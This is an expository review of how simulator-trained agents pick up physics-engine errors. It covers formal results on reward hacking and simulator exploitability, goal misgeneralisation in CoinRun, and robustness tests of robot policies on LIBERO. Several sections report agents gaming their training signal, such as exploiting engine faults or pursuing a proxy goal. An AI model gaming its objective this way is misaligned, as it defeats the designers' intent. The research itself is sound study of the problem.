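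The XLand paper describes its first-person movement as similar to DeepMind Lab's, where players slide along walls. If XLand's players slide too, an agent that learned to rely on sliding would find it as useful in the held-out tasks as in training, so this reliance could not be detected from the test scores. That doesn't undermine the experiment, which was about games in an invented world with no real counterpart, but it limits what can be concluded about an agent's grasp of real physics.

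*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added production rules to XLand. These rules turn some objects into others under certain conditions, such as when two particular objects touch. Players may see all, some or none of the rules. The aim was an agent, called AdA, that adapts to an unfamiliar task about as quickly as a person does. AdA keeps its memory between attempts at a task, so it can experiment first and use what it finds later.

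The new version adds hidden rules to the existing environment, which makes the tasks less predictable, but bodies can still move and collide as before. Memory across attempts also makes it worthwhile to look for exploits that work less often. In the example of the walking robot and its randomised simulators, testing for an exploit was worthwhile if it worked in more than 5 per cent of draws. If the robot has five attempts in each draw and needs only one test, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. AdA's training would therefore reward searching for engine errors if exploiting them raised its score, though this doesn't show that AdA learned to search for them.

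Kinetix, a 2024 project by Michael Matthews and colleagues, generates two-dimensional puzzles from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent must make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. After training on random puzzles, the agent faces hand-designed ones. These are a demanding test of whether it can control an unfamiliar machine, but they run in the same engine as the random puzzles, with the same errors.

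### Worlds and skills written by language models

Newer systems use language models to generate the tasks. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent follows written or visual instructions to build scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine, and turns the scenes into navigation tasks. It then adjusts their difficulty based on how the navigating agent performs. This adaptive training raised the success rate by 18 percentage points compared with training on fixed scenes. *SimWorld Studio* also reports that agents trained in generated scenes improved on unseen navigation benchmarks, and that more diverse scenes led to better generalisation.

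The system checks each generated scene for colliding objects, missing support and objects outside the boundaries. This should prevent some contact errors, such as those caused by a can that starts inside a basket's wall. But even in a scene that passes these checks, the engine can mishandle a collision once the agent starts to move. Similarly, better scores on a new benchmark are evidence that an agent hasn't learned an engine's artefact only if the benchmark computes movement without that artefact.

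*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear view of what agents learn from one engine, because its agents write down what they learn. A language model runs experiments in two-dimensional physics puzzles, and a second model turns the results into short rules for later attempts. Rules learned on easier levels raised success on a harder catapult level from 11 to 44 per cent, with no practice on that level.

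According to one of the agents' rules for the catapult itself, a low drop height gives the greatest range. The recommended starting height is −0.5, and a change of 0.25 is said to move the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. The general relationship might hold for a real catapult of the same design, but the numbers are specific to this simulation. Some of the range might also come from an error in how the engine handles the impact. Testing this would require building the same catapult in an engine with a different contact method, or building a real one out of wood.

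## 2022 to 2026: theorems on agents and imperfect simulators

Researchers found the exploits in Doom, in hide-and-seek and on robots by watching trained agents. These cases do not show whether a more accurate simulator would have been safe, or whether an agent that does well on enough tasks must learn its simulator's errors. Since 2022, theorists have proved general results on both questions.

### Two rankings that disagree

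The first definitions were about rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward used in training. It calls the pair hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the true reward but lower on the proxy. Training could then replace the better policy with the worse one while the proxy score rises.

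In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the designer values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to a clean attic than to a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never reverses the designer's ranking of two fixed cleaning plans.

That proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns 1 point under both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 from the proxy but 1.9 from the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any action probabilities, a proxy that never reverses the true reward's ordering of two policies must either rank all policies exactly as the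 true reward does or rate them all as equal.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* carries the definition over to simulators. The reward now stays the same, and what differs is the transition model, the rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π. The simulator and the world are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

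J_world(π) > J_world(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

For example, suppose the hopping robot's leg has a damping of 0.5 per second, and the engine again uses explicit Euler with a step of 0.01 seconds. If the robot pushes off at once, it moves at 1.4 metres per second in both the simulator and the world. If it first lets the leg vibrate for three seconds, it moves at 3.0 metres per second in the simulator but only 0.7 in the world.

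The definition depends only on the order of the scores, so a simulator that doubles every policy's score is not exploitable. A simulator that gets nearly every score right to within 1 per cent may still be exploitable, because small errors can change the order.

The paper also proves that any simulator exploit can be redescribed as a reward fault. For any exploiting pair, some second reward function ranks the worse policy higher even under correct physics. But some reward faults can't be redescribed as simulator exploits. Suppose the reward depends only on which of two buttons the agent presses, and one policy always presses the first button while the other always presses the second. A second reward that favours the other button reverses their ranking, but no change in the physics can. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between faulty rewards and faulty environments "necessarily fuzzy",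 because rewards and environments together define the task, but the proof supports this in only one direction.

### Why almost every imperfect simulator is exploitable

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. Under three conditions, an exploiting pair always exists:

- Some policies score better than others in the simulator, and some score better than others in the world.
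- The simulator and the world do not order all policies identically, ties included.
- The set of policies contains an open subset. This means that around some policy, every small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set.

The theorem assumes that the two orders differ, which does not by itself imply a reversal. A simulator that leaves out play in the gears might score two gaits as equal when one is slightly better, yet never score the worse of two gaits higher. Most designers would be happy with such a simulator, but the theorem rules it out, because a simulator that scores some unequal policies as equal must reverse the order of others.

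The proof works by finding a change to the policy that improves one score and worsens the other. For example, suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, and changes to them are measured in some very small unit. Raising the first number by one unit adds 1 to the score in both the simulator and the world. Raising the second by one unit has no effect in the simulator but adds 0.1 in the world. Raising the first by 0.05 and lowering the second by 1 therefore increases the simulated score by 0.05. The real score falls by 0.05, because it gains 0.05 from the first change and loses 0.1 from the second. The policies before and after the change form an exploiting pair.

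In this example, the gradients of the simulator's score and the world's score, the directions in which each improves fastest, are less than 6 degrees apart. To rule out an exploiting pair, the gradients would have to point in exactly the same direction for every policy. A policy's score is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the gradients line up throughout one small region, they line up everywhere. The two scores would then rank all policies identically, which the conditions exclude. Skalse and colleagues could use a simpler argument for rewards, because a policy's score is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities.

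The theorem still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best score, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

The theorem does not show that training will find an exploit, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example with two numbers, ordinary training would follow the simulator's gradient and raise the first number, which improves the real score just as much. The definition also counts cases that would do little harm, such as an excellent real gait that the simulator underrates. Skalse and colleagues consider the equivalent case for rewards much less worrying than the opposite one, because an agent is unlikely to stumble on a complicated behaviour that its training does not reward.

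They also give a reason not to assume an agent won't find an exploit just because it hasn't yet. Researchers had studied Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, for years before Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that an agent had learned to cartwheel instead. It beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

The condition about open subsets is also restrictive. A task with a million states and two actions has a million action probabilities to set. A neural network with 100,000 weights can reach only a thin slice of those combinations, and that slice contains no open subset, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the network. The argument about gradients still works if one takes them with respect to the weights, since a harmful step exists wherever the two gradients are not parallel. However, the theorem no longer guarantees that there is a point where they are not parallel.

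A designer might instead compare a short list of finished policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite list has a useful proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to that result and shows by counterexample that simulators have no equivalent guarantee. In the counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step under any physics, another never earns anything, and the third always falls in between. No simulator could rank these policies wrongly, so the missing guarantee is no reason to think that exploits are unavoidable on a short list.

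### How far ahead a simulator is safe

The paper then covers how large an exploit can be. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. If the reward at each step also lies between 0 and 1, h is the highest discounted total a policy can earn.

Let d be the transition error, the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Let ε be the tolerated inversion. An exploiting pair exceeds it only if the world prefers one policy by more than ε and the simulator prefers the other by more than ε. No pair can do so as long as the effective horizon is at most

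H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)] / 2

With a tolerated inversion of 1 reward unit, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√d. A transition error of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. A horizon of 1,000 steps would require an error of about one in a million.

The formula comes from a limit on how much one policy's score can differ between the simulator and the world:

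B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)·d)

If the simulator scores one policy more than ε above another, but its true score is more than ε below the other's, the simulator's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. At least one error is then larger than ε, which is impossible if B, the bound on each error, is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon. For h = 11 and d = 0.01, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

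A robot that earns 1 point per step until it falls can reach this limit. In the simulator, leading with the left foot never causes a fall, while leading with the right causes one with probability 0.01 per step. In the world, the risks are reversed. At a horizon of 11, the safe foot is worth 11 points and the risky one 10, so leading with the left is exactly 1 point better in the simulator and exactly 1 point worse in the world. No better general formula is possible without further assumptions.

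The square root may make long horizons look worse than they are, because a tolerance of 1 point is 9 per cent of the highest total at a horizon of 11 but only 1 per cent at a horizon of 101. If the designer instead tolerates an inversion of 10 per cent of the highest total, the same limit gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9d), which is about 12 steps for an error d of 0.01 and 1,112 for 0.0001.

The formula describes the worst case, and actual inversions can be far smaller. The paper compares the two in a small task with three states and a horizon of 10. Each policy uses the same action probabilities in every state, so a single number describes it.

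| Transition error | Largest actual inversion | Largest inversion the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The model with the largest error has a much smaller inversion than the one with an error of 0.64. The inversion depends on whether the errors favour the wrong policies, which d does not measure.

The theorem also assumes finitely many states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Using a finer grid of states does not solve this, because the transition error d measures only how much probability falls on the wrong states, not how far away they are. If a simulator without randomness puts a can one grid cell away from where it would really land, d is already 1, the same as if the can had flown across the room. The safe horizon for an inversion of 1 point is then two steps. Randomness can lower d. For example, if the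 can's landing place varies with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre in both the simulator and the world, a constant error of 0.025 millimetres gives a d of about 0.01. But d is also the maximum over all states, so one faulty collision at a thin wall can make it large even if the robot never goes near the wall.

For a physics engine, the safe horizon is more useful as a rule about how errors build up than as a number to calculate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous states and agents with partial observations to later work.

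### What a capable agent must have learned

Other theorems start from the agent. Under the good regulator theorem of 1970, even a policy that always takes the same action can count as a model, though people have long cited the theorem as proof that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more meaningful version in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a single goal (such as reaching a certain state), a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between two sequences. It must succeed at every such goal at least 1 − f times as often as the best possible agent, where f is its failure rate. The agent sees the full state of its environment and does not act at random. The environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

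An experimenter can work out the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices alone. Suppose a can dropped into a basket flies out again with probability 0.91. For different values of k, the experimenter asks the agent to drop the can 100 times and to signal with its first action whether it will aim for at most k ejections or for more than k. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. It switches when k is about 91, which gives an estimate of about 0.91 for the probability.

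If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the value recovered in this way, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))]

For the can, with goals of up to 101 sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.043. Longer goals lower this limit, even for an agent that fails often. But the limit is loose for rare events. If the can flew out only once in a thousand drops, the permitted error would be almost 0.005, about five times the probability itself, so an agent could stay within the limit even if it treated ejections as impossible.

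The theorem applies only to agents that pursue goals more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with reaching the right next state needs no model, because the transition probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. The theorem therefore does not entirely rule out Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour does not need internal representations because the world is its own best model.

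An experiment tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Two later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that real agents often act at random and rarely see the full state, and extends the result to such agents. For agents that act at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires agents to do well only on average, not at every goal. This is more realistic but gives a weaker guarantee. The error in the original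 theorem shrinks towards zero as goals get longer, but Nayebi's bound on the average error never falls below the agent's average shortfall. An agent that falls 2 per cent short of the best possible performance could therefore be wrong by 2 percentage points on average. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model only in the sense that someone could calculate the model from the agent's choices. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and situation would qualify. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

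### The environment in the theorem is the simulator

The transition probabilities in these theorems are those of the environment that determines the agent's success. If an agent has trained and succeeded only in a simulator, that environment is the simulator. For example, in PhysX with one benchmark's settings, the can flew out of its basket from 91 per cent of its resting positions, although a real can would have stayed put. An agent that met the theorem's conditions in that engine would have to encode a probability near 0.91. If it encoded the real-world value of zero, it would fail at goals it is supposed to achieve.

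Varying the tasks in open-ended training doesn't remove an engine's errors, because all tasks in that engine share them. The theorem further implies that as an agent becomes reliable at longer and more varied goals in a faulty engine, its choices must reflect the engine's faults more accurately, at least where the goals depend on them.

An agent that also copes with changes to its environment must know more. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision after someone has altered the environment in a known way. If the agent decides almost optimally after every such alteration, one can recover an approximate model of what causes what by finding the point at which it changes its decision.

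Suppose an agent bets on whether a box will slide down a ramp, and the box slides with probability 0.8 if left alone. A researcher then announces that she will hold the box in place in a fraction q of the trials. The box now slides with probability 0.8(1 − q), so a good bettor switches from "slides" to "stays" when q passes 0.375. Anyone who sees the value of q at which the agent switches can calculate the original 0.8. The researcher can also alter other variables, such as the ramp's angle or wetness, to find out which of them affect the box.

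The theorem requires the agent to handle every alteration of this kind to every relevant variable, including random mixtures of alterations. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is true of a bet but not of a robot that pushes the box. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that act on their surroundings, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they have not proved this.

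Domain randomisation seems close to what this theorem requires, but the researchers make all the changes inside the engine. An agent that handled all of them would have learned how mass and friction affect motion as that engine calculates it. To conclude that it had learned real physics, one would have to know that it could also handle the switch from the engine to the world, and nobody knows that before the real test.

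### Whether the theorems explain shortcuts

These results mostly show that shortcuts are possible, without explaining why they occur. The inversion theorem establishes that an exploit exists in nearly every imperfect simulator. Nearly every simulator is imperfect, yet many policies trained in simulation work well on real robots, so something else must determine which exploits matter. The theorem doesn't cover the two most likely factors, which are how much reward an exploit earns and how easily the learning algorithm reaches it.

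The theorems about agents apply to very capable ones, but many of the known shortcuts came from simple policies. The hopping robot's shortcut only requires it to delay its push. The Khepera controller that relied on perfect right-angle turns was a tiny network with one task, and no theorem implies that it contained any model.

An accurate model of an artefact does not lead an agent to exploit it either. If the goal is to keep the can in the basket, an agent that expects ejections will try to prevent them. In the real world, having learned the engine might make the agent waste time placing the can far from the walls, but that is not an exploit.

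An agent could also exploit a simulator error far too small for the theorem to guarantee that the agent's model reflects it. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.50 in the simulator and 0.51 in the world. That difference allows an inversion of 1 point at a horizon of just over 11 steps. But for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem guarantees a model accurate enough to tell 0.50 from 0.51 only if the agent can handle goals with more than 5,500 sub-goals.

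The recovery procedure may be more useful for this problem than the theorem itself. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, right or wrong, the same questions recover those beliefs. One could ask a simulator-trained agent to bet on how often a dropped can flies out of a basket, then compare its answer with how often a real can does. The agent would have to accept goals of that form, which most robot policies do not.

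## Testing with changed sensors and scenes, 2018 to 2026

Researchers cannot question most robot policies about their predictions, so they test a policy by changing its sensor input or moving an object. They keep the task and the physics engine the same and measure how much the success rate falls. If the task is still possible but the policy fails, its earlier success depended on whatever changed.

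These tests are good at finding coincidences in the training scenes, such as the link between colour and weight that the warehouse robot relied on. They can also show that a policy has only memorised a motion, and so has learned very little about either the engine or the world. They do not expose errors in the engine, because the engine stays the same throughout.

### The coin at the end of the level

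The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates as many levels as the researchers want, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few of them.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to head right, which had earned the same reward in training as heading for the coin.

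The agent might also have been heading for the wall that always stood next to the coin, so the researchers made this wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. A second part of the agent, which estimates future reward during training, had learned to associate reward with the wall instead. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them.

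A score in a changed scene needs to be compared with the score of a policy that ignores the changed feature, because such a policy can sometimes succeed by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that moved right at random, with or without jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. Learning to avoid monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

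This coincidence was easy to remove once the researchers knew about it. The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins throughout the level.

### Robots that reach for remembered positions

Researchers often test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The models usually learn these tasks by imitating recorded demonstrations. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for tiny differences in where the objects start. A model could therefore score above 90 per cent by repeating memorised motions.

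To check this, they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the model picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the model made nearly the same movement as before. They also moved the target object increasingly far from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and the stronger π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

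Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on seven kinds of change:

- The main camera moves up to twice as far away, moves around the scene, or turns by up to 10 degrees.
- The robot arm starts in a different pose.
- A language model rewrites the instruction.
- The lighting changes in colour, direction, highlights or shadows.
- The walls, table or floor have different textures.
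- The camera images contain blur or other noise.
- Extra objects appear, or the target object moves.

The table gives success rates in per cent for three of these models and for π0.5, which was not among the ten. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA, and the fifth column shows its results after further training on more than 20,000 recordings from varied scenes. The figures for π0.5 are those quoted in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

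| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.6 | – | 96.9 |
| Camera | 0.8 | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 72.0 |
| Starting pose | 3.5 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 76.6 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Background | 34.8 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 95.2 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 86.7 |
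| Layout | 28.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 86.0 |

Among these models, varied training gave the best results for moved cameras and noisy images, while π0.5 did best on all other changes. A camera at twice its usual distance makes every object look half as wide, though Fei and colleagues call some of these changes modest. The top score was lowest for changes to the starting pose, where varied training improved results by less than 9 points.

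Many of the models also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist, which can compensate for changes to the main camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of episodes. With both cameras blacked out, the same models almost always failed. When the main camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 56.4 per cent of tests, and a version without one succeeded in 10.4 per cent.

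Scores for single changes overstate how well a policy performs under several at once. Suppose one change preserves 80 per cent of a policy's successes and another preserves 60 per cent. If their effects were independent, the two together would preserve 48 per cent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials each, and the results were consistently worse than independence would predict.

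### When the correct action has to change

A policy whose score stays stable when an input changes may understand that input or ignore it. OpenVLA-OFT performed well with reworded instructions, but on one group of LIBERO tasks it did almost as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero.

Tests therefore need some changes that leave the correct action the same and others that require a new one. LIBERO-PRO includes both. The next table compares π0.5 with two models from 2026 whose papers also give scores for π0.5. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) presents a model that computes a compact numerical plan before it chooses its movements. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement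 learning to train a general-purpose language model that takes in camera images, reasons in words and outputs the next position of the robot's hand.

| Change | π0.5, from Tang and colleagues | π0.5, from Wu and colleagues | Numerical plan | Reasoning in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects look different | 96.0 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 60.2 |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 73.3 |
| Objects moved | 20.8 | 26.8 | 39.3 | 57.5 |
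| Different task | 0.75 | 24.8 | 37.1 | 57.4 |

The two scores for π0.5 on a different task, 0.75 and 24.8 per cent, conflict. Tang and colleagues took theirs from the original LIBERO-PRO results rather than running the model themselves, so a different version of the model or the benchmark could explain the gap. By either score, π0.5 does well when its usual motion still works and badly when the task needs a different motion.

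The model that reasons in words succeeded in 74.4 per cent of the unchanged LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9 per cent for π0.5, but it lost only 17 points when the objects moved or the task changed. It also depends less on one simulator. Training only in LIBERO raised the share of RoboDojo episodes in which it picked up objects from 10.7 to 39.9 per cent, although RoboDojo has a different simulator and a two-armed robot. After more training on two RoboDojo tasks, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled.

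These results show that the model can locate objects and follow instructions in new settings, but they are weaker evidence of how well it understands physics. A separate controller carries out each movement and normally brings the arm to rest before the model makes its next decision, so the model rarely has to predict how a moving body will respond to a force.

Policies can also memorise motions when trained without a simulator. Tsagkas and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot with demonstrations of two actions, rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 centimetres. When they told it to rotate the banana, it usually moved the banana back instead. Across four such experiments, it earned 95.8 per cent of the available points on the pairs of object and action used in training and 38.2 per cent on the swapped pairs. A similar failure in LIBERO is therefore not evidence that a policy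 has learned the physics engine's errors.

### Training on two views of the same moment

In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on pairs of images, using the fact that moving a camera does not change what the robot should do. They covered the wrist camera in every experiment so that it could not compensate for changes to the main one. A policy trained only with the normal camera position succeeded in 91.1 per cent of episodes with the camera in that position and 16.8 per cent when it was moved. The success rate was lowest, at 1.1 per cent, when the camera's distance changed.

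Huang and colleagues made the pairs by resetting the simulator to 338,575 moments from recorded demonstrations and rendering each moment from the normal camera position and from a different one. The correct action was the same for both images in a pair.

The model generates an action by starting from random numbers and adjusting them step by step. If u is the correct adjustment, and v₀ and v₁ are the model's predictions from the two images, training minimises

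½[(v₀ − u)² + (v₁ − u)²] + λ(v₁ − v₀)²

The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises disagreement between the two views, with a strength set by λ. If m is the average of the two predictions and d is half their difference, the sum equals

(m − u)² + (1 + 4λ)d²

Training penalises disagreement even when λ is zero and the second term disappears. The second term only increases the penalty, by a factor of about 2.8 with Huang and colleagues' settings.

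| Training images | Normal camera (%) | Moved cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Various cameras, no pairs | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Pairs, no disagreement term | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Pairs, with disagreement term | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Disagreement term applied to mismatched moments | 50.8 | 25.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on varied views, a form of domain randomisation, which accounts for 63 of the 70.4 points gained with moved cameras. The disagreement term accounts for the other 7.4. Comparing mismatched moments greatly reduced performance because it pushed the model toward the same action in different situations.

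The training and test cameras came from the same ranges, so the 87.2 per cent was measured under favourable conditions. However, the disagreement term also helped with some camera positions outside the range of the training pairs. On a real robot with cameras in new positions, the method raised success from 53.3 to 74.4 per cent.

### Signals that only a simulator supplies

Some simulated policies receive information that a real robot would not have. The engine stores the exact velocity of every object and can provide contact flags, which are 1 when two bodies touch and 0 when they don't. A real robot usually has to estimate velocity from a series of measurements and may not detect a light touch.

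Contact flags can also expose a policy directly to the engine's errors. When PhysX wrongly calculated that the can was inside the basket's wall, a flag based on that calculation would have been 1 even though they were not touching.

To measure how much a policy depends on such a signal, researchers can remove it, delay it or add noise. The delay and noise should resemble those of the real sensor. Suppose a camera measures an object's position every 20 milliseconds, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The error in a velocity calculated from two successive measurements then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1/0.02, or about 71 millimetres per second. If each image also takes 40 milliseconds to arrive, an object moving at half a metre per second will have moved 2 centimetres by then.

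Researchers can run the existing policy with the disturbed signal or train a new policy with it. Suppose a simulated robot hand normally succeeds in 90 per cent of trials, and the tests give these invented results:

| Disturbance | Existing policy (%) | Retrained policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact flags removed | 25 | 86 |
| Velocities delayed and noisy | 60 | 62 |

The existing policy relies heavily on contact flags, but the task hardly requires them, so the designers can leave them out of training. Retraining does not remove the loss from poor velocity measurements, so the real hand may need a better sensor, or the policy may need a memory to combine several measurements.

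The existing policy's score with a signal removed can exaggerate how much the policy relies on that signal. If all the contact flags are 0 while the hand holds an object, the policy receives a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, and this alone could lower its score. Retraining the policy without the signal avoids this problem. The score can also hide reliance if two signals carry the same information, because the policy can use one when the other is missing. Researchers then have to remove both together.

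Training on unrealistically clean signals can also worsen performance on the real robot, as Peng and colleagues found when they left sensor noise out of their puck-pushing simulator.

### Separating perception from dynamics

A policy that fails when the camera is moved may have a perception problem, misjudging where the objects are, or a dynamics problem, not knowing how they respond to a push or a grip. The CoinRun agents had neither problem, since they moved through the levels competently but pursued the wrong goal. Three controls help distinguish perception failures from dynamics failures.

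The most direct test of whether perception caused a failure is to give the policy the true state of the scene, such as the exact positions of the objects, instead of its own estimates from images. If it then succeeds, perception was the problem. This test requires a policy with separate parts for locating objects and choosing movements, or a new policy trained on true positions. Success shows only that the policy can handle the engine's version of physics.

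The true state must not depend on the camera. Tsagkas and colleagues gave one of their models the exact outlines of the relevant objects in each LIBERO image, but its success rate fell from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent when the camera moved. The outlines were still correct, but the model had learned which arm movement went with each position in the image, which held for only one camera position. Coordinates measured from the robot's base would have stayed the same.

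Researchers can also control for how hard it is to locate objects in the images. Suppose a separate network that locates objects is wrong by an average of 3 centimetres when the camera has been moved. Researchers can blur images from the normal camera until the network's average error is the same. If the policy succeeds in 70 per cent of trials with the blurred images but only 20 per cent with the moved camera, the difficulty of locating the objects doesn't explain the whole failure. The rest may come from the link between image positions and arm movements, as it did with the outlines. If the two scores are about equal, there is no sign of a further problem.

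The third control is brief adaptation. Researchers freeze the part of the network that chooses movements and retrain only the part that processes images, using a few recordings from the new camera position. If performance recovers quickly, the frozen part already contained the information about movement that the policy needed. Researchers should also give the same training to a network that never learned the task. If that network does equally well, the new recordings were enough to teach the task, and the recovery is little evidence of what the original policy had learned.

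The experiment by Huang and colleagues comes close to this control because their paired images added new views of the demonstrations but no new movements. The movements in the original recordings were therefore enough for a policy to succeed with moved cameras. But each of their policies started from the general π0.5 model and trained for 10,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy that failed could have recovered with a few new images.

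## Testing with changed physical laws, 2017 to 2026

In a rule perturbation, researchers change a physical constant or law, which sensor tests leave unchanged, and measure how the agent responds. An early example is *Schema Networks* (2017), in which Kansky and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of Breakout, a video game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They wanted to measure zero-shot transfer, meaning how well an agent plays the altered game without further training. An altered game is a rule perturbation only if its physics changes, for example if the ball bounces differently. Adding a wall changes only the scene.

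Researchers can change a constant, such as the strength of gravity, or the form of a law, such as how gravity depends on distance. They can also change a law without telling the agent and test whether it detects the change.

### What an agent's errors can show

Suppose an agent throws balls at targets on level ground, without air resistance. A ball that leaves the ground at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of

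d = v²/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If g is 10 metres per second squared, the agent has to throw at 6.3 metres per second to hit a target 4 metres away.

If researchers halve g, the same throw lands 8 metres away. An expert thrower would also miss at first on the Moon, so this miss is no evidence that the agent failed to learn physics. Later throws are more informative, because an agent that has learned the formula can work out the new g from one miss and then hit targets at any distance, whereas one that has memorised a speed for each distance may have to relearn each speed separately. Fast adaptation is weaker evidence that the agent has learned the formula if it trained with many values of g, as in domain randomisation, since it may only have learned to recognise which value applies.

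Adjusting one number is not enough when the form of the law changes. Suppose the acceleration of a falling body now depends on its mass m:

acceleration = g·√(m₀/m)

where m₀ is a standard mass. A ball with four times the standard mass accelerates half as fast and lands twice as far away. An agent that throws this ball first may conclude that gravity has halved for everything. If it then aims a standard ball at a target 4 metres away, the ball lands at 2 metres. The error has a pattern, which suggests that the agent expects all masses to fall alike, as they do in reality. Misses that had nothing to do with mass would not suggest this. However, a physics engine also makes all masses fall alike, so the pattern can't show whether the agent relies on the engine's errors as well.

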